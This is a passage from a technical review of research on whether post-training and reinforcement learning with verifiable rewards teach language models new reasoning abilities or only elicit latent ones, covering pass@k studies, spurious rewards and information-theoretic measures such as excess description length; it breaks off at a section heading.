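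Twenty-nine solutions can't contain most of the mathematics in a set of benchmarks, so the larger model must have learned much of it in earlier training. The small models serve as a control, like the model pretrained without Swahili. The same traces did little for them, so the traces alone were not enough. The 32-billion-parameter model still improved substantially when trained with a minimal form of LoRA that had only 0.03% as many adjustable parameters, so a large model's advantage isn't just having more weights to adjust.

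It could still be a better learner, like the chess model that picks up a variant from a few examples. The 32-billion-parameter model may have learned from the traces to check its work and abandon bad approaches, using mathematics it already had. The study concludes only that general reasoning "may already be partially latent" in larger models, and the evidence supports little more than that.

The failure of the small models is weaker evidence still. In *The Valley of Code Reasoning*, He, Shafique and colleagues (2025) trained two small models on increasing numbers of traces and found that their competitive programming scores first fell and then rose steadily. A model that gains nothing from 29 traces may need more. Ren and colleagues similarly found that several scores fell during training before rising above their starting point. But more training isn't always enough. When they trained a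 1.7-billion-parameter model with the same 20,480 solutions and eight passes that had helped the 14-billion-parameter model so much, it gained little on any test and got worse on some.

Training on about 20,000 traces from Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers with basic arithmetic to hit a target, raised the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model from 14.7% to 41.7% on AIME and from 44.1% to 53.0% on a test of graduate-level science. A number game can't teach graduate-level science, so that knowledge came from pretraining. The game could teach, or bring out, the habit of trying something, checking it and backing up. InternLM2.5, which has 20 billion parameters but started out weaker at reasoning, rose only from 1.7% to 2.3% on AIME after the same training. What a model has already learned seems to matter more here than its size.

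### Lambert's account of post-training

Lambert applies the idea of elicitation to all of post-training in *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, an essay for the newsletter Interconnects. He compares a base model to the chassis and engine that a Formula 1 team starts the season with. The team works on aerodynamics and other systems all year, and the best teams gain more during a season than from switching to a new chassis. He argues that post-training similarly extracts and amplifies valuable behaviours in the base model. His example is OLMoE Instruct, an open model whose average benchmark score rose from 35 to 48 between its first and second versions, although most of the pretraining stayed the same.

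The analogy supports a slightly different conclusion, that a good chassis makes large improvements possible without already containing them, since a car in October has parts it lacked in March. Lambert also uses "post-training" broadly, to include training on high-quality text near the end of pretraining. That training can add knowledge, so the 13 points OLMoE gained may not all come from elicitation.

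The main counterargument is that developers have kept improving models by fine-tuning them on enormous datasets, which looks more like teaching specific skills. Lambert cites OpenMathInstruct 2, where math performance improved with up to 14.3 million instructions. He replies that most of the gain came early in training, and that reinforcement learning on a few thousand problems can now far surpass those results. Citing Raghavendra and colleagues, he accepts that post-training can teach new skills, but he thinks it is often safer to assume that pretraining has already exposed a model to a skill.

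The shape of the learning curve is weak evidence that training first brings out existing skills. Early gains would fit that explanation, but many kinds of learning also bring diminishing returns. The number of problems is also a poor measure of how much feedback reinforcement learning supplies. If a developer samples 16 answers to each of 5,000 problems on each of 100 passes, the model receives eight million right-or-wrong judgments.

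In his later book, Lambert limits this account to light training recipes because developers now use much more computation for reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning for DeepSeek R1 took 147,000 hours of processor time, about 5% of the 2.8 million hours used to pretrain its base model. The extra computation makes it harder to argue that the training was too slight to teach anything, but it doesn't prove that a model learned something new, since much of it may be used to search for rare successes.

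### A difference of kind or of degree

If accessible support is the test, the difference between elicitation and teaching is one of degree, because success rates run continuously from almost 0 to 1 and someone has to choose the budget at which a behaviour counts as reachable. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) suggests that whether reinforcement learning creates capabilities may depend on the state of the model beforehand. It recommends measuring the extent to which complete correct solutions appear in the base model's output before training. It also cites an experiment in which models already had the component skills for a task but had not seen them combined, and reinforcement learning taught them combinations that carried over to other tasks.

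However, accessible support sometimes misses a difference in kind. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the Quillmere lighthouse is red or white, and the result is red. A base model that guesses will output "red" half the time, so the right answer is already accessible, and training it to output "red" every time only doubles the probability. By Li and Liu's test this is elicitation, yet training has added a fact that the base model could not have contained. The test works better with 100 such lighthouses, because the chance of guessing every colour correctly is less than 1 in 10³⁰.

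Those 100 lighthouses require 100 separate facts, and learning one doesn't help with the others. Elicitation often needs only one choice that applies to many questions, such as whether to write out the steps. Donoway and colleagues note that "4", "a simple addition problem" and "2 × 2" are all reasonable replies to "What is 2 + 2?", and that a single example can show which kind of reply is wanted. This may be why *Bits That Count* found that elicitation takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching. It could also help explain why *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* found that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the performance gap.

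A small amount of information can still teach something new if it is a short rule, such as the meaning of the invented symbol ◊. Whether an example teaches or elicits also depends on the model's earlier training. Donoway and colleagues report that first teaching a model a skill such as multiplication can turn a later task from teaching into elicitation, reducing the information the task requires by a factor of about 10 to 100.

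A model either knows an arbitrary fact, such as the colour of a lighthouse, or doesn't. But most skills have parts, and a model can have some of them without the rest. A base model might know its times tables, carry digits correctly nine times in ten, and have no method for keeping the columns of a long multiplication in line. One set of 50 worked examples could both make its carrying more reliable and teach it to line up the columns.

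## What reinforcement learning adds to reasoning

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) makes a model more likely to solve a problem on its first try. Researchers disagree about whether it also teaches the model to solve problems that its base model could not, or only elicits abilities the base model already had.

### Giving the base model more tries

The main evidence is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers to a problem is correct. To estimate it, a researcher samples n answers, where n is at least k, and counts the c correct ones. The standard estimate, from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), is

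pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k answers that contain no correct one. If one of four answers is correct, three of the six possible pairs include it, so pass@2 is 50%. The score for a whole test is the average over its problems.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), Yue, Chen and colleagues compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). They gave each model up to 1,024 tries per problem and counted a problem as solved if any try was correct. The trained models did better with one try, but the base models caught up as the number of tries grew and were ahead once it reached the hundreds. Problems that only the trained model solved made up at most 1%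 of AIME 2024 and of MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, found the same pattern with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model on 120 AIME problems:

| Tries per problem | Base model | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3% | 19.8% |
| 16 | 31.0% | 39.4% |
| 64 | 43.3% | 51.9% |
| 128 | 52.5% | 57.1% |
| 256 | 61.6% | 61.4% |

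The scores can cross like this if training makes the model reliable on some problems but unable to solve others. Suppose a base model solves each of 100 problems on 5% of its tries, and after training it always solves 60 of them and never solves the other 40. The trained model scores 60% however many tries it gets. The base model scores 5% with one try, but it exceeds 60% with 18 tries and reaches 96% with 64.

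### From crossing curves to "nothing new"

Yue and colleagues concluded that current RLVR mainly makes models more efficient at finding solutions the base model could already produce. They argue that training can't have added much ability if the base model eventually solves nearly everything the trained model solves, but this argument has several weak points.

The scores in the table depend only on final answers, so some of the base model's successes may be lucky guesses. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a model guessing at random would be right at least once in 256 tries 23% of the time, and in 1,024 tries 64% of the time. Extra tries also raise a base model's chance of a lucky guess more than a trained model's, because its answers vary more. In 16 tries at a problem, Zhang and colleagues' base model gave 9.4 different answers on average, compared with 8.0 for the trained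 model. Yue and colleagues read some of the base models' solutions to hard problems and found at least one with sound reasoning for most of the problems, so guessing doesn't explain their whole result.

Like accessible support, the conclusion also depends on the number of tries. Even 256 failures in a row are consistent with a success rate of about 1%. Conversely, a problem that the base model solves once in a thousand tries may count as solved at k = 1,024, although someone who needed the answer would hardly say the model could solve it.

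An overall score can also hide new solutions. If a model loses the ability to solve ten problems during training but learns to solve five others, it scores below the base model at large k. Yue and colleagues' count of problems that only the trained model solved is therefore better evidence than the crossing.

Finally, many of the training runs were short. Zhang and colleagues used a checkpoint from step 460, and a model might acquire new methods only after thousands of steps.

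### Readable answers, in time

A higher score after RLVR doesn't always mean better reasoning. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) followed an instruction-tuned Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters through 600 steps of RLVR. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's internal activations into thousands of features, many of which respond to something a person can recognise. They trained a single autoencoder on activations from all the checkpoints, so each feature stood for the same pattern throughout.

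The features that grew stronger responded mostly to arithmetic operators, the marks around formulas and the breaks between steps, while those that weakened responded more to the objects and units in the problem. About 86% of the strengthening happened in the first 50 training steps. Du and colleagues then added the strengthened features to the original model's activations, without training it, and graded its answers in two ways. Strict grading required a correct answer inside the tags used in training, while lenient grading accepted a correct answer in any form.

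| Model | Strict | Lenient | Answers with tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RLVR | 5.0% | 27.5% | 9.2% |
| Before RLVR, with features added | 19.2% | 33.3% | 60.0% |
| After RLVR | 17.5% | 30.8% | 53.3% |

The differences in lenient scores are well within the margin of error, so nearly all of the gain in the strict score came from format. After 2,000 more steps of training, the lenient score reached 40.8%, compared with 30.0% for the original model in that test. This may be a modest gain in reasoning, but the evidence isn't conclusive because the lenient scores in the table have margins of error of about eight points either way.

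Du and colleagues also looked at 29 grade-school problems that a Qwen base model, pretrained heavily on mathematics, got wrong before RLVR and right afterwards. When they sampled 64 answers to each problem from the base model, it solved all 29. But it was right on 23.5% of single tries on average, so most of these problems were not very hard for it. They had chosen the problems because the base model failed once when it took the most probable token at each step, and a single failure is weak evidence that a model can't solve a problem.

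A few solved examples in the prompt raised one model's score on the grade-school math test GSM8K from 39.6% to 74.8%, almost matching the 76.0% it reached with RLVR. On the harder MATH-500, the examples raised its score only from 36.0% to 45.2%, while RLVR raised it to 61.4%. The examples therefore produced nearly all of RLVR's gain on the easier test but only about a third of it on the harder one.

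A model can also lose points by running out of time. Most tests limit the number of tokens in an answer, and a model that hasn't finished by then scores zero. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 released RLVR models with the models they started from, on physics and mathematics, and divided each gain into three parts:

- **Finishing** is answering before the tokens run out.
- **Reliability** is being right more often after finishing.
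- **Reach** is solving problems that the starting model finished and got wrong in all eight tries, minus the same count in the other direction.

Suppose a model finishes 50% of its answers and gets 80% of those right, for a score of 40%. After RLVR, it finishes 90% and gets 85% of those right, for a score of 76.5%. If none of the 36.5-point gain comes from reach, Yang's method attributes 34 points to finishing (0.40 × 0.85) and 2.5 to reliability (0.50 × 0.05).

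With limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, finishing accounted for 82% of the changes in score. Yang then took the problems on which RLVR had helped models finish and score higher at 4,000 tokens. On these problems, the starting models scored 44% at 4,000 tokens and 80% at 64,000, while the trained models scored 68% at 4,000. Extra tokens therefore helped the starting models more than training had.

When each model had the limit used in its own training, the average gain in physics was 1.7 points from finishing, 2.6 from reliability and 0.3 from reach. Reach added at most 2.1 points on any of four problem sets. Yang also checked 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved, either by sampling more answers or by reading the solutions. Only 5 of them turned out to show a real difference in physics.

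The gains in reliability also seem to come from steps the starting model could already produce. For a sample of problems that the trained models solved more often, Yang had a language model pick out the step that made the difference. It found 26 such steps, all of which also appeared in other answers from the starting model. In 17 cases, the starting model's wrong answers included the step but failed to carry it through.

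This is strong evidence that RLVR adds little reach to models like these, but all 20 had trained on long written-out reasoning before RLVR began, and they may have learned any new methods then. The definition of reach is also strict, because it excludes problems on which the starting model ran out of tokens even once. Problems of this kind that the starting model never solved accounted for between a tenth and a third of the gain.

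### Rewarding answers at random

If RLVR mostly brings out what a model can already do, it might work even when the rewards are wrong. Shao, Li and colleagues tested this in *Spurious Rewards* (2025) by training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 mathematics model with random rewards. Its score on MATH-500 rose by about 21 points, compared with 29 when they rewarded correct answers. Random rewards often failed to help models from other families, such as Llama and OLMo.

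Random rewards carry no information about which answers are right, so the model can't have learned any mathematics from them. Shao and colleagues argue that the training algorithm limits the size of its updates in a way that reinforces whatever a model already tends to do. This Qwen model often worked through problems by writing code, even though it couldn't run it, and it did well when it used this approach. Training with random rewards made it use the approach more often.

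Wu and colleagues challenged this account in *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025). They gave the Qwen model the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, and it completed the rest word for word more than half the time. It could almost never do this with problems published after its release, so it had evidently seen much of MATH-500 in pretraining. On newly generated arithmetic problems, which it could not have seen, only accurate rewards consistently helped.

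If training with random rewards helped the model recall answers it had memorised, the gain is still elicitation, but it isn't evidence of hidden reasoning ability. The same doubt affects pass@k, because with hundreds of tries a base model may recall an answer it could not have worked out. Many of the experiments in this dispute use Qwen models and well-known tests. Zhang and colleagues removed AIME problems from their RLVR training data, but that doesn't show whether Qwen's pretraining data included them.

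### A few decisions the base model would not make

Zhang and colleagues also tested which of the trained model's choices mattered. They had the base model write solutions, but used the trained model's choice whenever the two models disagreed about the most probable next token. These substitutions, at about 4% of positions, recovered 90.5% of the gain from RLVR. *Sparse but Critical*, from Alibaba, had reported a similar result with a different rule for choosing the tokens.

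The trained model usually began with "Alright, I have this problem", and all the mixed solutions began with "Alright". Making the base model start with that word, with no other help, raised its score from 10.0% to 13.2%, about 35% of the gain. The size of this effect is uncertain, because starting with "Alright, I" raised the score only to 11.6%, and the base model's score varied by about two points between runs. The trained model's later choices added another 5.2 points, with a 95% interval of 3.1 to 7.6.

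Simple rules could not replace those later choices. The trained model wrote "Wait" about 5.7 times per solution, often before checking its work, while the base model wrote it 0.3 times. But when Zhang and colleagues forced the base model to write "Wait" at the start of a new section after a formula, its score fell to 4.5%. On the hardest problems that the mixed method solved, about three-quarters of the substitutions were ordinary changes of wording. RLVR may have taught the model when to stop and check, or improved many small choices not obviously related to checking.

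The researchers also tried power sampling, which makes a base model's most probable solutions more probable without further training. It recovered 18% of the gain on MATH-500 and gave no consistent improvement on AIME. Power sampling favours solutions that are likely under the base model, whether or not they are right, whereas RLVR favours correct answers. So RLVR does more than amplify the base model's most probable solutions, though it might still be reweighting solutions that the base model could produce.

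With 256 tries, the mixed method solved 67.5% of the problems, compared with 61.4% for the trained model and 61.6% for the base model, though the mixed method's lead over the base model could be due to chance. The trained model's choices were therefore useful on some problems that it failed to solve by itself, and its poor performance at large k partly reflects how little its answers vary. A model that loses to its base at large k may still have learned something useful. The 4% figure also doesn't show that RLVR changed little, since the mixed solutions averaged about 6,200 tokens and the trained model made roughly 250 choices in each.

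### Attempts to extend the model's reach

Longer training may give different results. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues reported that prolonged reinforcement learning expanded the range of problems a model could solve. Yang tested a later version of their model, trained for 3,000 steps. On physics and MATH-500, it reliably solved only three problems that its starting model had got wrong in all eight tries. But it had two of the five physics successes that Yang confirmed among all the models, so longer training may have had some effect.

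In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) applied RLVR directly to a trillion-parameter base model, far larger than those in the other studies. Pass@1024 rose early in training, then levelled off while the score on a single try kept rising. Tang and colleagues call these phases "discovery" and "sharpening", and suggest that each side of the dispute is right about a different stage of training. After 3,600 steps, the model solved 89% of AIME 2024 problems on one try, while a version with 104 billion parameters reached 72% after 5,200 steps.

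The early rise is evidence that RLVR can extend what a model solves within a large budget. However, the researchers raised the limit on response length from 4,000 to 64,000 tokens in steps during this stage, so some of the new solutions may have needed only longer responses. The levelling-off could also mean that few unsolved problems remained in the test. Tang and colleagues describe the discovered patterns as "dormant" since pretraining and hold that RLVR can't supply mathematical concepts that pretraining left out, so someone else could call their discovery phase elicitation.

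On the hardest problems, ordinary RLVR often has no correct answer to reward. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) tried to remove this obstacle in three rounds of training. In each round, they sampled 256 answers per problem from the model to find the problems it solved rarely or never. They fine-tuned it on 20 to 43 of a teacher model's solutions to such problems, then applied RLVR to a wider set of problems.

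Curriculum training raised pass@256 by 9.8 points on average across five models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. Counting each model separately, the starting models failed 538 test problems in all 256 tries. The curriculum-trained models solved 226 of these but failed 38 that the starting models had solved.

The teacher's solutions may have supplied the new methods, and RLVR may only have made the models use them more reliably. Cai and colleagues report no comparison with fine-tuning on those solutions alone, so we can't tell how much each contributed. Some of the starting scores are also suspiciously low. One model, a small Qwen3 trained on DeepSeek's reasoning, solved no AIME 2024 problems in one try and only 16.7% in 256 tries, although DeepSeek had reported a first-try score of 86%. The most likely explanation is that the test cut off the model's answers or failed to parse them.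 If so, part of the gain may come from learning to finish answers or format them correctly.

### Combining skills the model already has

Experiments with invented skills avoid many of these problems, because the researchers know what the model has learned. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025), Yuan, Chen and colleagues taught a model a set of made-up functions on strings of text, one at a time. They then used RLVR to train it on problems that required applying one function to the result of another. The model learned to do this, and the skill carried over to longer chains than it had trained on, and to a different task if the model already knew that task's separate skills. Supervised training on the same data had none of these effects.

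This is a case between elicitation and teaching. The model already had the functions, but it gained a general method for chaining them.

Qu's experiments in *Primitives and Paths* show that knowing individual operations isn't enough for a model to learn to combine them through RLVR. The experiments used two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds three to the first digit, dropping any carry. Applying F and then G to 12345 gives 23451 and then 53451. Each test problem required two to four operations, including both F and G. A program checked every intermediate string as well as the final one, so guessing the final string was not enough.

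Qu first gave copies of three small models different supervised training, then applied the same RLVR procedure to all of them. The table shows the results for Qwen3 with 1.7 billion parameters, on combinations that it had not seen:

| Supervised training | pass@1 before RLVR | pass@64 before RLVR | pass@1 after RLVR | pass@64 after RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| F and G separately | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
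| F and G, then 100 combinations | 6.4% | 18.0% | 45.2% | 48.2% |
| F and G, then 300 combinations | 75.1% | 89.3% | 98.8% | 100% |
| F only, then 300 combinations | 0.3% | 3.3% | 17.2% | 37.6% |

The model in the second row carried out F and G perfectly when asked for either one. But it never produced a complete solution to a combined problem in 9,600 tries, and RLVR taught it nothing. A Qwen2.5 model failed in the same way. After 100 examples of combinations, both models occasionally succeeded, and RLVR made them succeed much more often. It also raised pass@64, so the gain wasn't limited to problems already solvable within 64 tries.

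The third model, Gemma, also knew F and G and solved none of the test problems beforehand, yet RLVR raised its score to 47.6%. It seemed to be an exception until Qu checked the problems used in training and found that Gemma had already solved 6 of 2,000 at least once in 64 tries. Those few successes had apparently been enough to start the learning. Whether RLVR taught or elicited the skill therefore depends on whether one looks at the test problems, none of which Gemma had solved before, or at the skill of combining F and G, which it had already shown on rare occasions.

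### Which conflicts are only apparent

Qu sorts these cases into three regimes, according to what the model could do before RLVR:

- **Amplification.** The model knows the component skills and sometimes produces complete solutions. RLVR makes those solutions more frequent, which raises pass@1 much more than pass@k at large k.
- **Composition-limited.** The model knows the component skills but rarely or never combines them into a solution. RLVR can teach the combination if the model succeeds at least occasionally during training. Otherwise it needs help, such as examples or rewards for intermediate steps.
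- **Acquisition-limited.** At least one component skill is missing or unreliable, so the model probably needs supervised examples or more pretraining first.

On this view, Yue and colleagues' results are compatible with those of Yuan and colleagues, because Yue's team tested mostly problems in the amplification regime, while Yuan's team deliberately created the composition-limited regime. Cai and colleagues' results also fit, because the teacher's examples could have moved problems from the second or third regime into the first. The 29 grade-school problems were clearly in the first regime, and Yang's small figures for reach suggest that most of the released models' gains came from problems in that regime too.

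The regimes are easier to apply after an experiment than before it. Their boundaries depend on the number of tries and on how researchers divide a task into skills, and Qu hasn't shown that testing the separate skills predicts the result any better than pass@k alone. For example, the model in the last row of the table still failed every test of G by itself but used G correctly in some combinations. Researchers may not even agree on which skills to test for a competition mathematics problem.

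Two studies that applied RLVR directly to base models and tested them on mathematics still conflict. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the base model had caught up by 256 tries, while in Tang and colleagues' study, pass@1024 rose early in training. Supervised fine-tuning before RLVR can't explain the difference, because neither study used it. It did matter in work cited by Qu, where RLVR raised scores at large k when it began from a pretraining checkpoint, but mainly sharpened existing behaviour when supervised fine-tuning came first. The larger model, the longer training and the growing limit on response length are all possible causes. Separating them would require training models of both sizes for the same number of steps with the same limit, and checking the reasoning behind their rare successes.

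## Measuring how much information training has to add

Researchers who disagree about whether training taught a model anything new often accept the same experimental results but define "new" differently. Two proposals from 2026 instead measure how much information, in bits, training has to add. The idea is that training should need to add little information to bring out an ability the model already has, and more to build one it lacks.

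Both proposals use the link between how predictable a message is and how briefly it can be encoded. If a receiver expects a message with probability p, the best possible code can send it in log₂(1/p) bits. A message with a one-in-two chance takes 1 bit, and a message with a 1-in-1,024 chance takes 10. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, so it can supply such a code, and text it predicts well takes very few bits. The loss that fine-tuning reduces is this same code length. A loss of 3 bits on an answer means the model gave it a probability of one in eight.

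### The shortest program that reaches a score

Vergara-Browne and colleagues define a task by its inputs, how likely each input is, and a rule for scoring outputs. The complexity of a task T at a score of δ, written C(T_δ), is the length in bits of the shortest self-contained program that scores at least δ on average. A program that scores 90% on grade-school mathematics would need to include a way to read English, plan a solution and do the sums, so it would presumably be very long.

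C(T_δ | θ) is the length of the shortest such program when it can also use a model's weights, θ, at no cost. The difference between the two lengths is the information that the model contains about the task:

I(T_δ; θ) = C(T_δ) − C(T_δ | θ).

In these terms, the superficial alignment hypothesis is the claim that for many complex tasks, a short program with access to a pretrained model can achieve a high score. Vergara-Browne and colleagues see no principled way to decide what counts as short or high, so they plot the best score they can find for each program length.

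The definition puts the usual evidence for the hypothesis on one scale, because examples, adapters and prompts can all be parts of a program:

- **Examples.** The program contains compressed training examples and the code to fine-tune the model on them. The model itself does the compressing. If it gives each token of a 100-token solution a probability of one half, the solution takes 100 bits.
- **Adapters.** The program contains the numbers of a LoRA adapter, at 16 bits each, and adds them to the model. An adapter with a million numbers takes 16 million bits. The examples that produced the adapter don't count, because the program no longer needs them.
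- **Prompts.** The program contains a compressed prompt and puts it in front of every question.

The length also includes the Python script that does the work, but not the standard software libraries that the script loads.

### How far 4,358 bits go

Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested three base models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% without help. A program of 4,358 bits, or 545 bytes, raised the score of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 to 72.2%. On English-to-French translation, a 3,992-bit program raised the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, which scores a translation by comparing it with a reference version.

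Much of the 4,358 bits is overhead. The shortest programs were mostly prompts, and the script for running a prompt alone takes 3,704 bits. If this program was a prompt, its examples took only about 650 bits, the size of about 80 letters of plain text. That is too little to teach arithmetic and reading comprehension, so the model must have had those abilities already.

The result is less informative about what the base model was missing. Two short examples could stop the model from running on after its answer, show it where to put the number and get it to write out the steps, all at once. The number of bits doesn't separate a change of format from a change of method, so it can't show how much of the gain came from reasoning.

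Longer programs improved the score much less. With about 1.2 million bits, roughly the size of one ImageNet photograph, the same model reached 78.4%, a gain of six points from a program 275 times as long. Programs longer than that hardly helped. Prompts scored best at the shortest lengths, training on examples in the middle of the range, and adapters at the longest lengths.

Pretraining made high scores possible. With randomly initialised weights, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 never scored above 1.1% on GSM8K, whatever program the researchers used. After pretraining it reached 67.6%, but only with a program of about 5 million bits. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions such as "use only lowercase", the pretrained model's best score took about 25 million bits. After post-training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits scored little better on either test. Vergara-Browne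 and colleagues take this as a precise sense in which post-training surfaces what pretraining supplied, because the scores were already within reach and post-training made them reachable with much shorter programs.

But the researchers point out that the post-training data for these models included training material for both tests. The information that a base model needed from a 5-million-bit program may have moved into the weights. If a developer trains an adapter and merges it into the model, the merged model will always need a much shorter program, whether the adapter contained a habit of writing out steps or a thousand new facts. So the drop in length is compatible with both teaching and elicitation. To separate the two explanations, the researchers repeated the comparison on translation and on a test of whether one sentence follows from another, but they draw no explicit conclusion from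 the results.

### Replies to the critics

Raghavendra and colleagues found that mathematics scores keep rising with more fine-tuning data, and both they and Lambert took this as evidence against the superficial alignment hypothesis. Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that a task's complexity can be low at one score and much higher at another. A model that reaches 72% with a few thousand bits may need millions for the next few points, so the two findings don't contradict each other. This is a good reply to the argument from slow improvement, but it also makes the hypothesis harder to refute. Without fixed limits on length and score, almost any curve will look superficial at some point.

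Chen and colleagues retrained only a model's output layer and counted whatever this failed to recover as more than superficial. When Vergara-Browne and colleagues plotted this method on their own scale, it gave neither short programs nor high scores. An output layer is a long program, at roughly 2 billion bits for Llama-2 7B. Vergara-Browne and colleagues also see no reason to limit superficial knowledge to what a linear layer can express. But Chen and colleagues wanted to know whether the processing inside the network had to change, and a program's length doesn't show that.

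They make a similar point about BitDelta, a method that compresses the difference between a base model and its tuned version to about one bit per parameter. Supporters of their view cite it as a sign of how little fine-tuning adds. But for a model with 3 billion parameters, that is still 3 billion bits. The extended GSM8K training set takes only about 30 million bits, and training on it can't have added more information about the task than it contains.

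### Counting what the model absorbs

Donoway and colleagues measure what happens during training instead of searching for a short program afterwards. Excess description length (EDL) adds up the model's loss on each training example just before it trains on that example, then subtracts what the final model would need for the same number of new examples:

EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − n × L_test,

where ℓᵢ is the loss on example i when the model first meets it, and L_test is the final model's average loss on a held-out test.

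Donoway and colleagues explain the formula with two people, Alice and Bob, who have identical copies of a base model and have agreed on how to train it. Alice has four questions and their answers, while Bob has only the questions. Alice uses the model's predictions to encode the first answer for Bob, which takes 4 bits because the model gave that answer a probability of one in sixteen. Both then train on it, so their copies stay identical. The model now predicts better, and the remaining answers take 1, 0.5 and 0.5 bits.

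Alice has sent 6 bits, and Bob can now reproduce her trained model exactly. If that model has an average loss of 0.5 bits per new question, sending four new answers would take 2 bits, so the EDL is 6 − 2 = 4 bits. The 2 bits are uncertainty that training didn't remove, and the other 4 went into the weights in a form that helps with new questions. Developers can calculate the EDL from an ordinary training log and a test score. If they train for more passes over the same data, the number of bits Alice sends stays the same and only the final test loss changes.

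EDL can also be negative. If the model in this example overfitted badly and ended with a test loss of 2 bits, its EDL would be 6 − 8 = −2. After training, the model would be worse at predicting new answers than it had been, on average, at predicting the training answers as it learned them.

### Toy models

Donoway and colleagues use several simplified cases to show what EDL does and doesn't count. In one, every answer is one of four letters chosen at random. Each answer takes 2 bits to encode before training, and each new one still takes 2 bits afterwards, so the EDL for 100 examples is 200 − 200 = 0 bits. A model could memorise all 100 answers and the EDL would still be zero, because the memorised answers don't help with the next question.

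At the other extreme, a single example can be enough to teach a model a rule. Suppose a model treats 1,024 rules as equally likely, and each rule gives a different answer to a certain question. Encoding the right answer takes 10 bits, and that answer identifies the rule. If the model then answers every new question perfectly, the EDL is 10 bits, even though the model uses that information on thousands of later questions. Donoway and colleagues use this case to explain why elicitation can require so little information.

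They go too far in adding that a yes-or-no answer can carry many bits about the rule even when the answer is fairly predictable. If only one of the 1,024 rules implies "yes", a "yes" does carry 10 bits and identifies the rule. But a "no", which is far more likely, eliminates just one rule. Averaged over both outcomes, the answer gives about 0.01 bits. On average, an answer can't provide more information about the rule than the answer's own unpredictability, which for yes or no is at most 1 bit.

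EDL behaves very differently when the model has to learn many separate things. Suppose a test uses 100 unfamiliar units, such as the gross, and each problem involves one of them at random. The model's loss on a problem is 4 bits if the unit hasn't appeared in training, and zero if it has. After n examples, the chance that a particular unit hasn't appeared is about e^(−n/100). The expected EDL is then 400 × [1 − (1 + u)e^(−u)] bits, where u = n/100.

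| Training examples | Total EDL (bits) | EDL per example (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.9 | 0.19 |
| 100 | 106 | 1.06 |
| 179 | 214 | 1.19 |
| 1,000 | 400 | 0.40 |

The first ten examples took about 38 bits to encode, but the model had been trained on so few units that ten new problems would still take about 36, a difference of only 2 bits. As training covers more of the units, each example becomes more useful, because the total reflects what the model can do on the whole test. The EDL per example peaks at about 1.8 examples per unit. After that, most new examples repeat units that the model has already learned.

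Output format can obscure this pattern. Suppose encoding the first example takes 12 bits for the wording "The answer is" and 6 bits for the answer, and that the model learns the wording at once but makes no progress on the answers. With one example, the EDL is 18 − 6 = 12 bits. With ten, it is still 72 − 60 = 12 bits, so EDL per example has fallen from 12 bits to 1.2 although the model has learned nothing about the task. If the loss on the answers then falls steadily to zero over 1,000 examples, EDL per example rises to about 3 bits, but someone who stopped at ten examples would have seen only the fall. Donoway and colleagues therefore recommend scoring only the answer tokens, or teaching the format beforehand.

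EDL also depends heavily on what the test contains. If a skill saves 5 bits on a question but applies to only 1% of the questions, learning it lowers the average loss by 0.05 bits. A model could therefore gain an important but narrow ability with hardly any effect on EDL.

### Two shapes of curve

These cases suggest a way to tell elicitation from teaching. If a model only needs to learn which of its abilities to use, the first examples should be the most informative, so EDL per example should fall as the dataset grows. If the model lacks many of the pieces it needs, EDL per example should rise before it falls.

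Donoway and colleagues report that both patterns appeared in a companion paper's experiments on Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion, and a TinyStories model with 1 billion. The tasks included arithmetic and reasoning, and *Bits That Count* adds reading comprehension, science questions and instruction following. In some elicitation cases, a few bits from a single example recovered a large part of the model's best performance.

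As a control, the researchers shuffled the answers so that they no longer matched the questions. EDL fell to nearly zero, so it does not simply measure how much training took place. Teaching a model multiplication beforehand reduced the information that a later task required and changed the shape of that task's curve from the teaching pattern to the elicitation pattern. This is the best evidence in the work, because the researchers knew exactly what they had added. It shows that prior knowledge can produce a falling curve, but it does not rule out other causes.

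The experiments also showed that LoRA adapters fall behind full fine-tuning when they have to learn too much information per trainable parameter. The limit was roughly 0.01 to 0.1 bits per parameter for elicitation and more than 1 bit for teaching. An adapter with a million parameters would therefore begin to fall behind at between 10,000 and 100,000 bits for elicitation, and at more than a million bits for teaching.

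Donoway and colleagues have no theory that explains these limits, and the low limit for elicitation is puzzling. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Many Bits Can an Adapter Write?*, measured how much data adapters can memorise and found a couple of bits per parameter. That is close to the limit for teaching, but at least ten times the limit for elicitation. Adapters in the elicitation experiments probably had unused capacity, so something else must have limited them.

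### Training a hundred parameters

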